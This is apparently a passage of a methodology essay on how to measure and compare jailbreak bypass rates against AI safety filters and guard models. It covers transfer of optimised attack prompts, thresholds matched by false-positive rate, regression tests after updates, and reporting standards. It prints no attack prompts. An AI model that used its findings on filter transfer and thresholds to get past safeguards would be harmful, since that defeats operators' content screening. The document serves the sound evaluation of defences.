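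Chouldechova et al. and Nguyen et al. both recommend a simple baseline in which the unmodified request is repeated as many times as the attack is allowed to try. If a text filter always gives the same answer to the same text, repetition achieves nothing, so the equivalent baseline is the same number of rewordings made without feedback.

### Two filters under one attack

Suppose a tester optimises an attack on filter A and then runs the prompts on both A and B. The rate for A is best-case and the rate for B is zero-shot, so A will usually look weaker, even if it is the better filter. In the OptJail matrix, for example, prompts optimised on ShieldLM bypassed ShieldLM more often than GPT-4.1 (99.0% against 97.0%), while prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 bypassed GPT-4.1 more often than ShieldLM (97.5% against 92.5%).

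The tester can avoid this by running a separate search on each filter with the same budget, which suits an operator worried about determined attackers. If the operator is more concerned about copied prompts, the tester can optimise prompts against a third filter and run them on both. Several source filters are better than one, because a single source filter may resemble one of the two more closely, and Angell and colleagues found that similarity helps jailbreaks transfer between language models.

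Feedback to the attack is harder to equalise if A returns a score and B returns only a verdict. An operator who will deploy both as they are should keep this difference in the test, because real attackers would get the same feedback. A developer who wants to know which classifier is better at recognising harm should hide A's scores from the attack.

Averages over several attacks can mix the protocols without anyone noticing. Wang and colleagues report an average bypass rate over nine attacks. Six of these generate prompts without regard to the filter, and three produce different prompts for each filter. The table splits their averages for two guard models, both used as input filters with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

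| Guard model | All nine | Six that ignore the filter | Three that vary by filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | 28.0% | 24.5% | 35.0% |
| WildGuard | 35.2% | 35.5% | 34.7% |

GuardReasoner's lead comes entirely from the attacks that aren't adapted to the filter. Three adaptive attacks are too few to show that the two models are equally robust to such attacks, but the overall average hides the possibility that they are.

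The choice of attack can reverse the ranking of two filters even when the protocol is the same. On the weapons questions used by McKenzie and colleagues, a paraphrasing attack did better against Llama Guard 4 than against WildGuard, while ReNeLLM had an ASR of 28% against Llama Guard 4 and 100% against WildGuard. Neither attack used the filters' answers.

### Equal false-positive rates

McKenzie and colleagues could compare their six filter models fairly in one respect, because they adjusted every pipeline to refuse the same share of harmless queries, 15%. They collected the filters' scores on 4,000 queries and the model's answers, then chose thresholds that kept total refusals within 15% and split those refusals as evenly as possible between the input and output filters.

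In an invented example, this adjustment reverses the ranking of two filters, X and Y, tested on a fixed set of attack prompts. Both filters have a default threshold of 0.5.

| Filter | Threshold | Harmless texts blocked | Attack prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 10% | 20% |
| Y | 0.5 | 2% | 35% |
| Y | 0.3 | 10% | 12% |

At the default thresholds, X appears to be the stronger filter. But when the tester leaves both classifiers unchanged and lowers Y's threshold until Y also blocks 10% of harmless texts, Y lets through fewer attack prompts than X. Wang and colleagues compared filters without matching their false-positive rates, which ran as high as 22.1% in their tests.

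The common rate should be close to one an operator would accept. McKenzie and colleagues call 15% impractically high for most uses, and chose it knowing that it favours the defence. A filter that does best at 15% may not do best at the 0.1% that Anthropic used for several of its classifiers, because the two rates put the filter's threshold at different scores.

In the example, the tester can change Y's threshold after the attack because the prompts are fixed. A best-case test requires a new search at the new threshold. If the original search stopped as soon as a prompt passed the filter, its final prompts may score just below the old threshold, and a slightly stricter threshold could block many of them. An attacker who searched against the stricter filter might still get through.

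Some filters, such as prompted language models, may return a verdict without a score that could be thresholded. *BioFirewall* (2026) compares general language models with a dedicated classifier for biosecurity screening by setting the classifier's threshold to match each model's false-positive rate. By one reading of its answers, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless records and caught 28.1% of dangerous ones. At the same false-positive rate, the classifier caught 92.1%.

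Setting a threshold for a low false-positive rate requires many harmless texts. With the 362 in *BioFirewall*, about four texts determine a 1% threshold, so a few unusual ones could shift it considerably. The actual rate may also differ from the target. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, a threshold meant to give 5% false positives gave 5.7%, and one meant to give 10% gave 11.1%.

### One filter over time

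After an update, an operator can rerun the same prompts to check whether old weaknesses have returned. But, as with OpenAI's regression tests, the results can exaggerate the improvement if the prompts came from a search on the old version.

Suppose a search got 90% of prompts past version 1, and the same prompts have a 40% bypass rate on version 2. If a new search on version 2 succeeds on 85%, the best-case rate has fallen by only five points. The other 45 points of the apparent 50-point drop reflect the attacker's need to search again, which may delay attackers but doesn't stop them. Kanwat's retrained guard also had a low bypass rate that rose under a new search.

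The operator should also rerun a fixed set of harmless texts. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies guardrails that read a model's internal state and keep the same threshold when developers update the model. It classes a guardrail as damaged if the update at least doubles its false-positive rate or cuts it by at least half. A text filter's false-positive rate could shift in the same way if its provider retrains it and customers keep their old settings. A lower bypass rate after such an update may mean only that the filter now blocks more text of every kind, including harmless text.

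### Which published rates a reader can convert

| Published figure | Figure wanted | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Either protocol, fixed prompts | The other protocol | None needed, because the rates are the same |
| Zero-shot rate among prompts that passed the source | Zero-shot rate among all prompts | Multiply by the pass rate on the source, assuming the dropped prompts would also fail on the target |
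| Best case, with a log of every attempt | Best case at a smaller budget | Count the passes within the smaller limit, if the attack doesn't plan around its budget |
| Fixed prompts, with the filter's scores | Rate at another threshold | Recount |
| Zero-shot rate | Best-case rate | Only a lower limit on what an attacker with access could achieve, if the filter's answers are consistent |
| Bypass rate | ASR for the same attempts | Only an upper limit |
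| Best-case rate, iterative attack | Zero-shot rate | Not possible |

A zero-shot rate can't be calculated from a best-case rate alone, because the ratio between them varies between tests. In the tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed, excluding the guard model, transferred prompts succeeded 97% as often as prompts developed for the safeguard being tested. In the image-guard tests in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, transferred attacks succeeded less than 5% as often. A best-case rate of 75% could therefore correspond to a zero-shot rate of 73% or 1%.

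Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often define attack success rate ambiguously and omit the calculation from their published code. They add that a comparison often can't be corrected afterwards without detailed logs, and they had to run new experiments for their own case study.

### What to report

- Source filter: the results of Angell and colleagues suggest that a zero-shot rate belongs to a pair of systems, so the target's name alone is not enough.
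- Target filter, with its version: an update can change how a filter behaves at the same threshold, which is the problem examined in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*.
- Feedback: McKenzie and colleagues' search received a score from the stand-in filters and only a pass or block from the target, so the two searches had different amounts of help.
- Budget: a new limit on answers, with fewer parallel searches, reversed the order of two attacks in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues.
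- Selection rule: Chouldechova and colleagues traced a comparison of 89% with 31% to the best of 392 answers on one side and a single answer on the other.
- Threshold, with the false-positive rate counted at that threshold: *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) recalculated a published false-positive rate of 50% and got 1.5%, or 23 of 1,500 harmless items. The original code had estimated the rate by interpolating between other thresholds.
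- Retest: Monteuuis and colleagues saw success rates fall by 12 to 24 points when a success had to survive ten verdicts.
- Judge, with its precision and recall on human-labelled answers: the judges in Gao's test would have reported ASRs from 3% to 53% for the same answers.
- Sample size, for harmful and harmless texts separately: a 1% threshold in *BioFirewall* depended on about four harmless records.
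- Full transfer matrix: in Alotaibi and Ahmed's matrix, the safeguard being tested accounted for 97.7% of the variation in success rates and the source of the prompts for 0.7%. Without the guard model, the shares were 66.7% and 8.5%. An average over the whole matrix would have hidden how much one strong safeguard affected the result.
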